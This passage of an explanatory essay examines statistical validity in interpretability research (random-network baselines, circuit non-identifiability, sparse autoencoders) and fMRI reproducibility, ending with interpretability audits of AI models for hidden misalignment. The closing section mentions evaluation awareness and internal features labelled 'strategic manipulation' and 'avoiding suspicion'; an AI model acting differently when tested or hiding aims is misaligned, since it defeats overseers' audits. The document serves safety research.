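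This matters for pooling. Suppose an untrained network's averaged gradient at pixel $i$ is noise $g_i$ with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, unrelated to the image. With a black baseline, the attribution is $x_i g_i$, where $x_i$ is the pixel's brightness. If the noise follows a bell curve, the mean absolute attribution is

$$\mathbb{E}|x_i g_i| \approx 0.8\,\sigma\,\mathbb{E}|x_i|$$

The pooled map is then the average image multiplied by a constant. For aligned images such as retinal scans, it would show convincing anatomy. The signed average would go to zero.

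Later work questioned how much the original test reveals about a method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects and trained separate networks to recognise different ones, such as the digit or the shape. Both plain and guided backpropagation now highlighted the object that determined the label, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network. When an image has only one prominent object, a good map and an edge detector may highlight the same thing. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) adds that the outcome depends on how researchers draw the random weights. A failed check is therefore evidence about a method on a certain kind of data and does not settle whether the method works elsewhere.

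*GNN-VIEW* (2026), a study of network models of the Earth system, used the similarity between random networks' maps as a baseline for judging the trained model's maps. It randomised all the weights five times and applied integrated gradients to each version. The random models' maps resembled one another more than they resembled the trained model's maps. If the similarities had been equal, the maps would not have distinguished the trained model from a random one.

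### Interpretable features in random transformers

The same question applies to sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a dictionary of features. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained them on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of the same models with random weights. A language model described each of 100 features per dictionary from the text that activated it. It then used the description to judge whether marked words in other passages activated the feature.

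The scores for trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the trained version did better in the smallest. A control that gave each occurrence of a word a new random vector scored near chance.

The interpretability of features in the random control may come from the words in the input. A random network still assigns the same starting vector to "Tuesday" each time the word occurs, so a dictionary can learn a feature for "Tuesday". That description of the feature is correct, but it would be equally correct for a network that had learned nothing. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words, and found that features became less tied to single words in the later layers of trained models but not of random ones.

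Other methods are less likely to report features that aren't there. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) searched directly in models' raw dimensions and ran the same search on untrained versions. Of 175 concepts, it found none in untrained Qwen 3.5-4B and Gemma 3-4B, and 11 in untrained Mistral 7B. An unsupervised search found only one candidate feature across the three untrained models, and it responded to unrelated words such as "widely" and "itched". The paper tested only one random version of each model, so it could have missed rare false findings, but the result shows that a method can find no features where training has put none.

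A test can also put the randomness in the dictionary and leave the language model intact. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) froze parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values and trained the rest. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for changing the model's behaviour through individual features. Ordinary dictionaries scored 0.90 and 0.72.

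The baseline that matched ordinary dictionaries in interpretability was only partly random. Each feature direction could turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction (a cosine of at least 0.8). With 73,728 features, many random directions start at slightly less than a right angle to any given target, so a turn of that size can bring one much closer. The match is therefore strong evidence that interpretability scores don't show that a dictionary is sound, but weaker evidence that the dictionary learned nothing. In a separate simulation with known features, three of four types of autoencoder recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance.

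### A p-value against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, turns such comparisons into a test. The researcher chooses a statistic that measures how well an explanation fits, such as the accuracy of a probe, then runs the entire analysis on the trained network and on $B$ null networks. The p-value is calculated as in a permutation test, with null networks in place of shuffles. It equals $(1+k)/(B+1)$, where $k$ is the number of null networks that score at least as well as the trained one. The test is valid for any $B$ because, if the trained network were another draw from the null, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all $B+1$ networks. The smallest possible p-value is $1/(B+1)$, which is 0.048 with 20 null networks and 0.0099 with 100.

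The paper applies the test to three probing experiments, each with 100 null networks.

The first experiment trained linear probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the language model BERT's activations, averaged over the words of each text. With 1,000 texts, probes on every layer clearly beat guessing, but none could be distinguished from probes on BERT with random weights. This is probably because an average of random word vectors still reflects which words occurred, and a word like "awful" or "wonderful" often reveals the sentiment. The advantage over random networks grew in later layers, so a larger study might detect it. BERT may have learned something about sentiment, but these probes are not evidence that it has.

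The probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, examined single words in 500 sentences. BERT's middle layers did significantly better than random networks, but its other layers did not. Much of the information about a word's part of speech comes from the word itself. For example, "the" is an article in any network. Comparing the probes with guessing instead of random networks would credit BERT with this information.

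The third experiment tested whether Pythia-160M represents geography, using probes that predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the null networks kept the trained word embeddings, the vectors that represent words before any further processing, and had random weights everywhere else. Probes on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and this fell to about 38% by the last random layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was about 25 standard deviations of the null results.

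The gap of 25 standard deviations mainly reflects how little the random networks varied, so the size of the improvement is the more useful number. The choice of null also determines what counts as learned. This null kept the trained embeddings, so the experiment measures what the layers add to them. The embeddings also got their geographic information from training, so much more would have counted as learned if the null had used random embeddings.

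Searching many layers calls for the corrections described earlier. With 12 layers, a Bonferroni correction requires p < 0.0042, which no result can reach with fewer than 239 null networks. Recording the best layer's score in each null network and comparing the trained network's layers with those maxima requires fewer null networks.

### Testing a circuit against random circuits

An untrained network with random weights is a poor null for a circuit because it can't perform the task, which leaves no performance for a circuit to preserve. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, 2024) instead compared known circuits with random circuits from the same trained network. They also wrote three stricter tests of what an ideal circuit should do.

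- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to outperform each other.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of the rest should be unrelated to that of the full model.
- Minimality: removing any edge should matter more than removing a useless one. To find out how much a useless edge matters, the researchers added random paths to the circuit and removed edges from those.

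| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two circuits that programmers built into a network | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Next variable name in Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Recipient of a gift (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Year after a start year (GPT-2 small) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures are more informative than the passes. In the equivalence and independence tests, a circuit passes if the data show no significant departure from the ideal, so a test with too few prompts would pass a bad circuit. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often this happens. The minimality failures had practical consequences, since about half the edges of the year circuit and a fifth of those of the gift circuit could be removed without much loss of faithfulness.

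All four discovered circuits did well against random circuits. The two from GPT-2 small were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Knocking out a circuit was a less reliable test. When the researchers replaced activations with those from corrupted prompts, knocking out all of GPT-2 small did less damage than knocking out the circuit alone.

Discovered circuits must be compared with random circuits of the same size. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) measured how often pairs of analyses led to different conclusions about the same behaviour. When circuits of all sizes were pooled, the discovered ones seemed less stable, with 73% of pairs disagreeing compared with 68% for random circuits. This was an artefact of the mix of sizes. Among circuits of equal size, the discovered ones were more stable, with 27% of pairs disagreeing compared with 42% for random circuits.

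Beating random circuits is no longer much of an achievement. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), all six tests involving random baselines were significant after correction for the false discovery rate. It is harder to choose among circuits that all beat the baseline. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran several discovery methods from 30 random starting points per task and compared circuits of the same size from the same method. The circuit with the higher faithfulness score sometimes performed worse on held-out prompts.

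### Two pathways, three correct circuits

Even a perfect score may not single out one circuit. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that this is a deeper problem than false positives, and illustrates it with a tiny network. The input $X$ is 0 or 1. Two components copy it, so $A = X$ and $B = X$, and the output is 1 if either component is 1:

$$Y = A \text{ or } B$$

An experimenter tests a circuit by setting every component outside it to 0. The first two columns of results below show each circuit's output for the two possible inputs. In the last two columns, the input is 0 but the experimenter forces one component to 1. A component outside the circuit still stays at 0, so the circuit predicts that forcing it has no effect.

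| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A forced to 1 | X = 0, B forced to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit {A} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit {B} | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit {A, B} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| No components | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits match the network exactly on ordinary inputs, so no number of additional ordinary inputs can distinguish them. Statisticians call such a problem non-identifiable. A confidence interval would still suggest complete certainty, because each circuit's average faithfulness is 1 with a standard error of 0.

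Intervening on single components does distinguish the circuits {A}, {B} and {A, B}. Forcing A to 1 rules out {B}, forcing B to 1 rules out {A}, and only {A, B} predicts both results. Adding more interventions like these can shrink the set of circuits that predict every result correctly, but cannot enlarge it.

The scores depend on the direction of patching. Take $X = 1$ as the clean input and $X = 0$ as the corrupted one. Copying A's clean value into the corrupted run fully restores the output, so A scores 1, and so does B. Copying A's corrupted value into the clean run changes nothing, because B still carries the signal, and both components score 0. Depending on the direction, a pooled map would show both components as essential or both as irrelevant, with no variation between inputs in either case. Patching in both directions reveals that A and B are redundant.

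In this example, the experimenter knows which interventions to try. In a large network, a backup may become active only in some contexts, and nobody has a list of interventions that is certain to expose it.

### Competing circuits in trained networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternative explanations for networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits in it that performed the task perfectly on their own, and these had an average of 536 consistent logic-gate interpretations each. When they started instead from two candidate algorithms, they found 159 perfect ways to locate them in the network.

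Larger networks had more explanations, and training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number. A network that must do more with the same neurons has less room for redundancy. It is unclear whether the problem is as severe in language models, which have many more neurons but also perform many more tasks.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found competing circuits for the gift task in GPT-2. After finding one, they searched for another with a penalty on reusing its edges. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges and shared only 96, a Jaccard index of 0.04. Each was 100% accurate with all edges outside it set to zero.

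These circuits don't behave quite like A and B. Removing A from the tiny network does no harm because B takes over, but removing either GPT-2 circuit reduced accuracy to about 46%, even though all but 96 edges of the other circuit were still in place. Perhaps the shared edges are crucial. Or perhaps each circuit works only when the rest of the network is silent, in which case the search may have found two ways GPT-2 could do the task, rather than two ways it normally does. The result still shows that accuracy in isolation doesn't identify a unique circuit.

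### Better methods, true mechanisms, simplicity and usefulness

Some researchers would address these problems with better methods instead of more statistics. *Certified Circuits* (2026) provides circuits that are mathematically guaranteed to remain stable when the dataset changes within set limits. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers guarantees for vision models, including that a circuit agrees with the model over a continuous range of inputs or patched values. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, however, argues that many methodological improvements, such as random baselines, are themselves statistical remedies.

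In the tiny network, agreement over all inputs would certify {A}, {B} and {A, B}. A guarantee over patched values would rule out {A} if the range allowed B to be 1, because the output would then be wrong for $X = 0$. This suggests that better methods can solve the problem if they test interventions as well as inputs.

Mechanistic realists hold that a network implements a particular algorithm, which researchers can discover. Causal abstraction makes this precise. A researcher proposes an algorithm, maps its variables onto parts of the network's activations, and copies those parts from one run into another. The algorithm passes if it predicts the resulting outputs.

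Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task can be mapped onto any algorithm that solves it, as long as the mapping can be arbitrarily complex. In their experiments, flexible non-linear mappings reached 100% accuracy on the gift task even in language models with random weights. Linear mappings were nearly perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy rose with the model's ability to do the task. Here, the comparison with partly trained checkpoints favours restricting the mapping.

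The restriction to linear mappings needs its own justification. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that nobody has yet found a pretrained large language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. A realist can therefore defend the restriction as an empirical bet about language models. But identifiability matters more to a realist, because evidence that fits several algorithms can't show which one is the true one.

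Scientists usually break ties by preferring the simplest explanation, and this would eliminate many needlessly complicated circuits. In the tiny network, however, simplicity can't decide between {A} and {B}, because A and B are interchangeable. Worse, it rejects {A, B}, the only circuit that predicts the effects of intervening. Simplicity is safer for choosing among explanations that have already predicted those effects correctly.

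Finally, one can judge an explanation by its usefulness rather than its uniqueness. {A} predicts $Y$ as well as {A, B} does, but an engineer who wants to switch the behaviour off needs to know about both components, because disabling A alone would not stop it.

Judging whether a probe is useful also requires a baseline. A sentiment probe that works well on BERT may be a good filter for film reviews, but if it works equally well on a network with random weights, a simple classifier that counts words might filter them equally well without BERT.

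## Analysts' choices and the reforms that followed

Several circuits can fit the same network, and which one a researcher finds depends partly on the method of analysis. Brain imaging offers just as much choice. Carp (2012), in *On the Plurality of (Methodological) Worlds*, identified ten steps of an fMRI analysis at which published studies differ, such as smoothing and the correction for head movement. With two to four options per step, there were 6,912 ways to analyse the same scans of 13 people. The z-value of a typical voxel differed by 3.4 between the lowest and highest results, which is enough to turn a non-significant result into a significant one. The peak of activity appeared in 672 different places in the left hemisphere alone.

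The most extreme of 6,912 analyses differ more than two ordinary ones would, and researchers may never use some of the combinations. But in an earlier survey of 241 published studies, Carp counted 207 combinations of methods.

### Seventy teams, one dataset

Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues tested how much such choices matter in practice by giving the same scans to 70 teams (*Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, 2020). All but one of the teams had published fMRI research before. The scans came from 108 people who had accepted or rejected gambles with an equal chance of winning one amount or losing another. Each of nine hypotheses predicted how activity in a particular brain region would relate to a feature of the gambles, such as the size of the possible gain. The teams had up to 100 days to answer yes or no to each hypothesis, using their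 usual methods. They also submitted their maps from before and after thresholding.

No two teams analysed the data in the same way. On one hypothesis, 84% of teams said yes. On three others, 6% said yes to each, and on the remaining five, between 21% and 37% did. On average, 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, out of a possible maximum of 50%. On the most divisive hypothesis, 26 teams said yes and 44 said no, so two teams picked at random would contradict each other 47% of the time.

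At least four teams reported a significant result for each of the nine hypotheses, so a researcher willing to try enough methods could have found support for any of them.

Teams with smoother maps were more likely to answer yes. But the amount of smoothing they deliberately applied did not predict their answers, so the relevant smoothness probably also came from other steps, such as how they handled head movement. The choice of software and of correction for multiple tests also seemed to matter, but the evidence was inconsistent.

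Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues also tested whether researchers could predict the outcome. Before the results became public, they opened two prediction markets, one for members of the teams and one for outsiders. Traders bought and sold shares whose value depended on how many teams had answered yes to each hypothesis, so the final price was the traders' collective estimate of that number.

Both groups were far too optimistic. The average price implied that 60% of teams would report a significant result in the members' market and 69% in the outsiders' market, but the actual average was less than a third. Members ranked the hypotheses almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.96 between prices and results. They knew their own team's answers and tended to trade accordingly. The correlation for outsiders was 0.55, which can't be distinguished from chance with only nine hypotheses.

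Analysis teams do not always disagree this much. *fNIRS reproducibility varies with data quality, analysis pipelines, and researcher experience* describes a similar project that drew 38 submissions and used fNIRS, which measures blood oxygen with light. At least 80% of teams agreed on five of the seven hypotheses about groups. By the same standard, the fMRI teams agreed on four of nine. But the two projects tested different hypotheses, and some effects are easier to detect than others.

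### Agreement before thresholding

The teams' thresholded maps overlapped very little. Among voxels that at least one team had marked as active, the typical overlap between maps was 0 to 0.06, depending on the hypothesis. Some teams found no active voxels where others found tens of thousands. The maps were much more alike before thresholding, with an average correlation of 0.18 to 0.52 overall and 0.44 to 0.85 within the largest group of similar maps.

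Two teams' maps can correlate perfectly and still have no overlap after thresholding. Suppose one team's z-values at five voxels are 5.0, 4.2, 3.6, 2.0 and 0.5, and another team's values are 60% as large. At a threshold of 3.1, the first team reports three active voxels and the second reports none.

Taylor and colleagues, who recommend fading out weak results instead of hiding them, argue that the teams' results looked contradictory mostly because of thresholding. The teams' maps had similar patterns but differed in strength. Taylor and colleagues also removed people one at a time from a group of 47 in the same dataset. One removal cut the number of significant clusters by 25% and another raised it by 18%, while the faded maps hardly changed.

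Using the same threshold for every team would not have solved the problem. When Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues applied one threshold and one set of region boundaries to every team's map, the answers varied about as much as before. The two teams in the example also use the same threshold, and they disagree because their values differ in strength.

However, a correlation doesn't measure strength. If the second team's values were 10% as large, the correlation would still be perfect, although that team would have found practically nothing. The answer to a yes-or-no hypothesis depends on the strength of the evidence, so the teams' disagreement was partly real.

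For two of the hypotheses, seven teams produced maps that were roughly the reverse of the main group's. Four of these teams had used models that failed to separate the response to the size of the gain from the general response to the task. Comparing unthresholded maps revealed this mistake, which yes-or-no answers alone would not have shown.

### Seven settings for one circuit

Méloux and colleagues ran a similar experiment on circuits, varying the settings instead of the teams. In one test, they used the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.2 1B and the year-completion task. They found one circuit with each of seven configurations and compared it with the median circuit, which they took as the centre of the set. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model give different answers. The number of shared edges can be calculated from the circuits' sizes and the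 Jaccard index.

| Scoring method | Pooling | Activity outside the circuit replaced with | Edges | Circuit error | Edges shared with median circuit | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Average activity | 28 | 0.19 | 28 (the median circuit) | 1.000 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 16 | 0.571 |
| Gradients at the two end points only | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 16 | 0.20 | 13 | 0.419 |
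| EAP, one gradient | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 23 | 0.20 | 15 | 0.417 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Sum | Average at each position | 33 | 0.41 | 14 | 0.298 |
| EAP-IG, activations | Sum | Corrupted prompt | 17 | 0.20 | 4 | 0.098 |
| EAP-IG, inputs | Median | Corrupted prompt | 10 | 0.20 | 3 | 0.086 |

The circuit in the last row has almost the same error as the median circuit but shares only three edges with it. The overlap is low partly because the circuits differ in size. A circuit of 10 edges can't have a Jaccard index above 0.36 with one of 28, even if the larger circuit contains all 10.

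The last row also differs from the first in two settings, and the second row helps separate their effects. Replacing average activity with activity from the corrupted prompt removed 12 edges and added none. Most of the disagreement therefore appeared when the researchers also pooled by the median instead of the sum.

The sum and the median are different estimands. A component like F in the earlier example, which matters on only 5% of inputs, has a high sum but a median of zero. Two circuits based on different estimands can therefore differ without either being wrong, but a reader who sees only "the circuit for this task" cannot tell which estimand the analyst used.

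The same change of settings can also make no difference. In GPT-2 small, on the gift task, both versions of the sum and the median gave the same 20 edges. Switching from inputs to activations did change the result there, producing a circuit of five edges, only one of which was among the 20. An auditor therefore can't assume that a setting that made no difference in one model will make none in another.

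The table is good evidence that settings change the circuit, but the equal errors are not yet good evidence that very different circuits work equally well. All five circuits tested with corrupted prompts had an error of 0.20, whether they had 10 edges or 23. On the gift task in the same Llama model, circuits of three and 12 edges both had an error of 0.69. Circuits this small may hardly affect the output, and the error may mostly reflect the activity that replaces the rest of the network. Measuring the error with no edges would test this.

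Méloux and colleagues compared the selected edges and not the underlying scores, so it is unclear whether circuits agree better before thresholding. The closest evidence comes from 330 circuits they found for the year task in GPT-2 small while varying the data and several settings together. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any circuit. Of these, 44 appeared in at least half of the circuits, and the most common appeared in 92%. Random selection would almost never produce this much repetition, so the circuits seem to share a core.

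Researchers could test this directly by correlating the full lists of scores from different settings. Most edges have scores near zero, so a rank correlation over all of them might mainly compare noise. Repeating the comparison with only the edges that at least one setting selects would help.

### Deciding on the analysis in advance

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses and the analysis plan before seeing the data. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study whatever the outcome. Both make it harder to try many methods and report only the one that worked.

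Neither reform would have made the 70 teams agree. Their hypotheses were already fixed, and each team could have registered its methods in advance and still reached a different answer. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues acknowledge that preregistration limits individual researchers' freedom but doesn't remove the variation between them.

A vague plan is of little help even when only one team analyses the data. Wacker, Paul and Scharfenecker (2026), in *Brain Association Studies in 2024*, cite research on brain waves in which hundreds of defensible analyses gave a significant result in the predicted direction and hundreds of others gave a significant result in the opposite direction. The plan must therefore cover every step, which is difficult when the best choice depends on unforeseen features of the data. An alternative is blind analysis, in which researchers make every decision and fix every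 error before they look at the relevant results.

Estimates of how many researchers preregister vary widely. *Reproducible brain PET data analysis* cites a 2022 survey of 283 fMRI researchers, in which 57.6% had preregistered an fMRI study and 14.1% had written a registered report. Only 55% of those who had preregistered were willing to do so for their next study. Wacker and colleagues examined 515 studies published in 2024 that linked brain measurements to differences between people. Of these, 26 (5%) mentioned a preregistration, and none used blind analysis.

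These figures are compatible. Someone who has preregistered one study out of 20 counts as a yes in the survey, and researchers who care about preregistration may be more likely to respond. Wacker and colleagues also included methods other than fMRI. *Shedding light on functional near-infrared spectroscopy and open science practices* compared the number of preregistrations with the number of publications and found that the trend was at least upwards until early 2022.

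In the 2024 sample, 81% of the 26 preregistered studies found at least one significant link, compared with 97% of the others. The difference is consistent with preregistration reducing selective reporting, but researchers who preregister may differ in other ways, and 26 studies is a small sample. Only 12 of the 26 confirmed a registered prediction. In 15, researchers had collected at least some of the data before registering, which makes it harder to rule out that they had looked at it first.

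### Shared checklists, formats and maps

Other reforms make an analysis easier to check. In his survey of 241 papers, Carp found that many did not describe important decisions. In 2016, the Organization for Human Brain Mapping's Committee on Best Practices in Data Analysis and Sharing (COBIDAS) published detailed lists of what an imaging paper should report. With a complete description, other researchers can repeat the analysis, but they still don't know how many other analyses the original team tried first.

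The Brain Imaging Data Structure (BIDS) is a standard way to name and organise files, so that the same software can read data from any laboratory. The program fMRIPrep relies on BIDS and carries out the early steps of an analysis, such as head movement correction and alignment, in a standard way. *fMRI data of mixed gambles*, which describes the scans used by the 70 teams, reports that the organisers shared them in BIDS format, along with a version already processed by fMRIPrep.

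Of the teams in the main comparison, 48% used data already prepared with fMRIPrep and the rest prepared the data themselves. The two groups did not differ significantly in how often they reported a positive result. This comparison doesn't show whether the fMRIPrep teams agreed more with one another. Shared preparation can remove accidental differences in the early steps, but the teams still had to choose a statistical model, a threshold and the boundaries of each region.

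If everyone uses a standard pipeline with a flawed step, their results will agree because they share the same error. The invalid cluster tests showed that a default setting in popular software can affect thousands of papers.

The evidence for sharing unthresholded maps is more direct. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues statistically combined all the teams' maps and found support for four of the nine hypotheses. A majority of teams had accepted only one of those four. Combining the thresholded maps would have lost every moderate effect that individual teams had cut off. Public archives such as NeuroVault let researchers combine maps from different studies in the same way.

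However, journals still mostly print thresholded maps. Taylor and colleagues write that few researchers have adopted faded maps, though many software packages can now produce them.

### Running many analyses at once

In a multiverse analysis, researchers run every defensible analysis instead of choosing one, and report the range of results. This was the main recommendation of the many-analysts study. Carp's 6,912 analyses were an early example.

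The results of a multiverse are difficult to combine because they all come from the same data. Suppose 55 analyses each give a z-value, and their noise has a correlation of 0.5. The usual way to combine independent results is to add up the $K$ values and divide by $\sqrt{K}$. If nothing is active, the standard deviation of the combined value should be 1, but here it is

$$\sqrt{1 + (K-1)\rho} = \sqrt{1 + 54 \times 0.5} \approx 5.3$$

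A combined z of 5 would then be unremarkable, though it would look like overwhelming evidence to anyone who treated the analyses as 55 separate studies. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* develops methods that account for this dependence and applies them to the maps of 55 of the 70 teams.

These methods assume that every analysis in the multiverse is valid. Four teams in the many-analysts study used a model that measured the wrong thing, and including such analyses moves the average away from the truth. The choice of which analyses to include can therefore also affect the result, and researchers could preregister it.

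A multiverse analysis also needs data on how analyses behave in general. *HCP Multi-Pipeline* (Germani, Fromont and colleagues, 2025) shares the results of 24 common fMRI analyses for 1,080 people performing simple movements, both for individuals and for 1,000 groups of 50. Other researchers can use these results to study which choices matter most without running the analyses themselves. *The Comet Toolbox* provides software for multiverse analyses of brain networks. Such tools make the method easier to adopt, but their existence does not show how many researchers use it.

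A multiverse analysis is easier to run on circuits. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing how the circuit changes with the settings and disclosing when a mechanism appears only under a particular configuration. They also suggest varying how the prompts are corrupted. When they corrupted prompts by adding random noise, the circuits in GPT-2 small changed with the strength of the noise. Here too, researchers can be asking different questions when they use different settings, so averaging over all the settings may produce a circuit that doesn't answer any of those questions.

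### Larger samples

Better analysis can't make up for too little data. Statistical power is the probability that a study detects an effect that exists. It depends on the size of the effect, the noise, the threshold and the number of people. *Power failure* (Button et al., 2013) estimated the median power of neuroscience studies at about 21%.

Low power makes it likely that a study will miss a real effect. It also makes published findings less trustworthy, as *On the validity of fMRI mega-analyses using data processed with different pipelines* notes. Let $\pi$ be the share of tested effects that are real, $P$ the power and $\alpha$ the false positive rate. The share of significant results that are real is then

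$$\frac{\pi P}{\pi P + (1-\pi)\alpha}$$

If one in ten tested effects is real and $\alpha$ is 5%, then 64% of significant findings will be true in a field with 80% power, but only 24% will be true in a field with 14% power. The false positive rate of each test is the same, but the second field detects fewer real effects, so false positives make up a larger share of its significant findings.

Studies of differences between people are especially vulnerable because the correlations are small. Wacker and colleagues consider a correlation of 0.1 realistic in most cases and 0.2 optimistic. The 2024 studies that appeared to have collected new data had a median sample of 80 people.

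| True correlation | Power with 80 people | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14% | 783 |
| 0.2 | 43% | 194 |
| 0.3 | 78% | 85 |

As in Yarkoni's example, only overestimates pass the threshold. With 80 people and a true correlation of 0.1, significant estimates average about 0.27. This bias remains even if each study tests a single preregistered correlation, as long as journals publish only significant results.

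*Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (Marek et al., 2022) demonstrated the problem using brain scans of about 50,000 people. Links between the brain and behaviour were smaller than researchers had thought. At typical sample sizes, estimates were inflated and often failed to replicate. Replication improved only as samples grew into the thousands. An hour of scanning costs roughly $1,000, so few laboratories could afford samples that large on their own.

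Researchers later looked for less expensive solutions. Spisak and colleagues (2023) replied that models combining many brain measurements can replicate with moderate samples. Kang and colleagues (2024) showed that study design also matters, because an effect is easier to detect when participants differ more in the trait of interest. Ooi and colleagues (2025) found that longer scans can partly substitute for more people, but only up to a point. According to Wacker and colleagues, even the more optimistic researchers now agree that such studies need at least hundreds of people.

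This requirement does not apply to every brain map, because a group map shows the average response to a task, which can be much larger than a link between the brain and personality. If the average effect is half the standard deviation between people, a study of 34 people has 80% power in a single region chosen in advance. But if the same study searched the whole brain, correcting for 50,000 tests would reduce its power to less than 5% at any one voxel.

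### Has practice changed?

The clearest change is in correction for multiple tests. *An Updated Survey on Statistical Thresholding and Sample Size of fMRI Studies* (Yeung, 2018) compared a new survey with three earlier ones.

| Publication years | Papers | Source of papers | No formal correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007–2012 | 241 | Broad search | 41% |
| 2010–2011 | 100 | Six leading journals | 19% |
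| 2010–2011 | 814 | Seven leading journals | 6% |
| 2017 | 388 | Broad search | 4.4% |

The surveys of leading journals covered some of the same years as the first survey but found far fewer uncorrected results. The rates therefore depend heavily on which papers a survey includes, and the rows do not form a simple trend. The first and last rows are the most comparable because Yeung based his search on the earlier method. They suggest a large improvement, though differences in how the surveys counted papers may account for some of it. Yeung recorded only the strictest threshold in a paper's main analysis, so he would not have counted uncorrected results elsewhere in the paper.

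A corrected result can still be unreliable if the correction is invalid. Among the 2017 papers that used cluster tests, 53% chose a threshold looser than 0.001 or did not report one, compared with about 61% in the survey of seven journals. Yeung concluded that statistical practice had hardly changed since the early 2010s. That is fair for cluster tests, but uncorrected results had nearly disappeared. His survey also ended in July 2017, a year after the alarm over cluster tests, and researchers had probably analysed the data for many of these papers before then.

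Lenient thresholds persisted partly because researchers could cite a paper in their defence. *A citation analysis of (f)MRI papers that cited Lieberman and Cunningham (2009)* examined 225 papers that cited an article recommending a relatively lenient threshold. Of these, 152 cited it to justify their own threshold, but only 30 used the values it recommended. Another 78 used various other uncorrected thresholds with a minimum cluster size, mostly without explanation.

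Sample sizes have grown slowly. The median fMRI study had 28.5 people in 2015 and 33 in 2017. The 2024 studies of individual differences had a median of 101, but many of them reused large public datasets. Of the 399 that appeared to have collected new data, about 83% had too little power to detect a correlation of 0.2, and only two had enough to detect a correlation of 0.1.

More researchers seem to calculate power in advance. *Published correlational effect sizes in social and developmental psychology* cites a survey that found such calculations in 6.9% of neuroimaging studies from 2017 and 6.4% from 2018. The figure was 16% in the 2024 sample. The two surveys covered different kinds of studies, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

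Of the 2024 studies, 96% reported at least one significant link between the brain and a psychological measure. Because the samples were small, Wacker and colleagues take this high rate as a sign that many of the links are false positives. The rate is less surprising than it seems, because a study that tests 20 independent links has a 64% chance of at least one significant result even if none of the links is real. But this also means that one significant link among many tested is weak evidence.

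None of these surveys measured whether findings had become more replicable. There is direct evidence that larger samples help, because Marek and colleagues drew samples of different sizes from the same data and counted how often a result recurred. Tests on resting scans also show that valid correction methods produce fewer false positives. There is much less evidence of this kind for preregistration, checklists and shared formats. Researchers could test the reforms by repeating a random selection of studies from before and after them, using samples large enough to detect the original effects, and comparing the success rates. The published literature can't replace such a project, since only three of the 515 studies from 2024 were direct replications.

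## Which safeguards an interpretability audit should adopt

The choice among these reforms matters most for interpretability audits, which examine a model's internals to inform a decision about its use, such as whether to release it. An error in an audit can lead people to deploy an unsafe model, whereas a wrong circuit in a research paper may mislead other researchers for a while.

Developers already draw on such audits. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe hidden misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with the developer's intentions. One of the four claims supporting this conclusion rests on the company's alignment assessment, which for recent models includes examining their internals.

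### What current audits do with a model's internals

In its 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a report on the company's tests of the model, Anthropic compared the model's internal representations at different stages of training. It also inhibited the representations of evaluation awareness (a model's recognition that someone is testing it) and measured how the model's behaviour changed.

An audit of Claude Mythos Preview came closest to the pooled maps discussed so far. According to the third-party summary *White-Box Interpretability*, Anthropic trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model, then used gradient attributions to find causally important features. These features had labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion".

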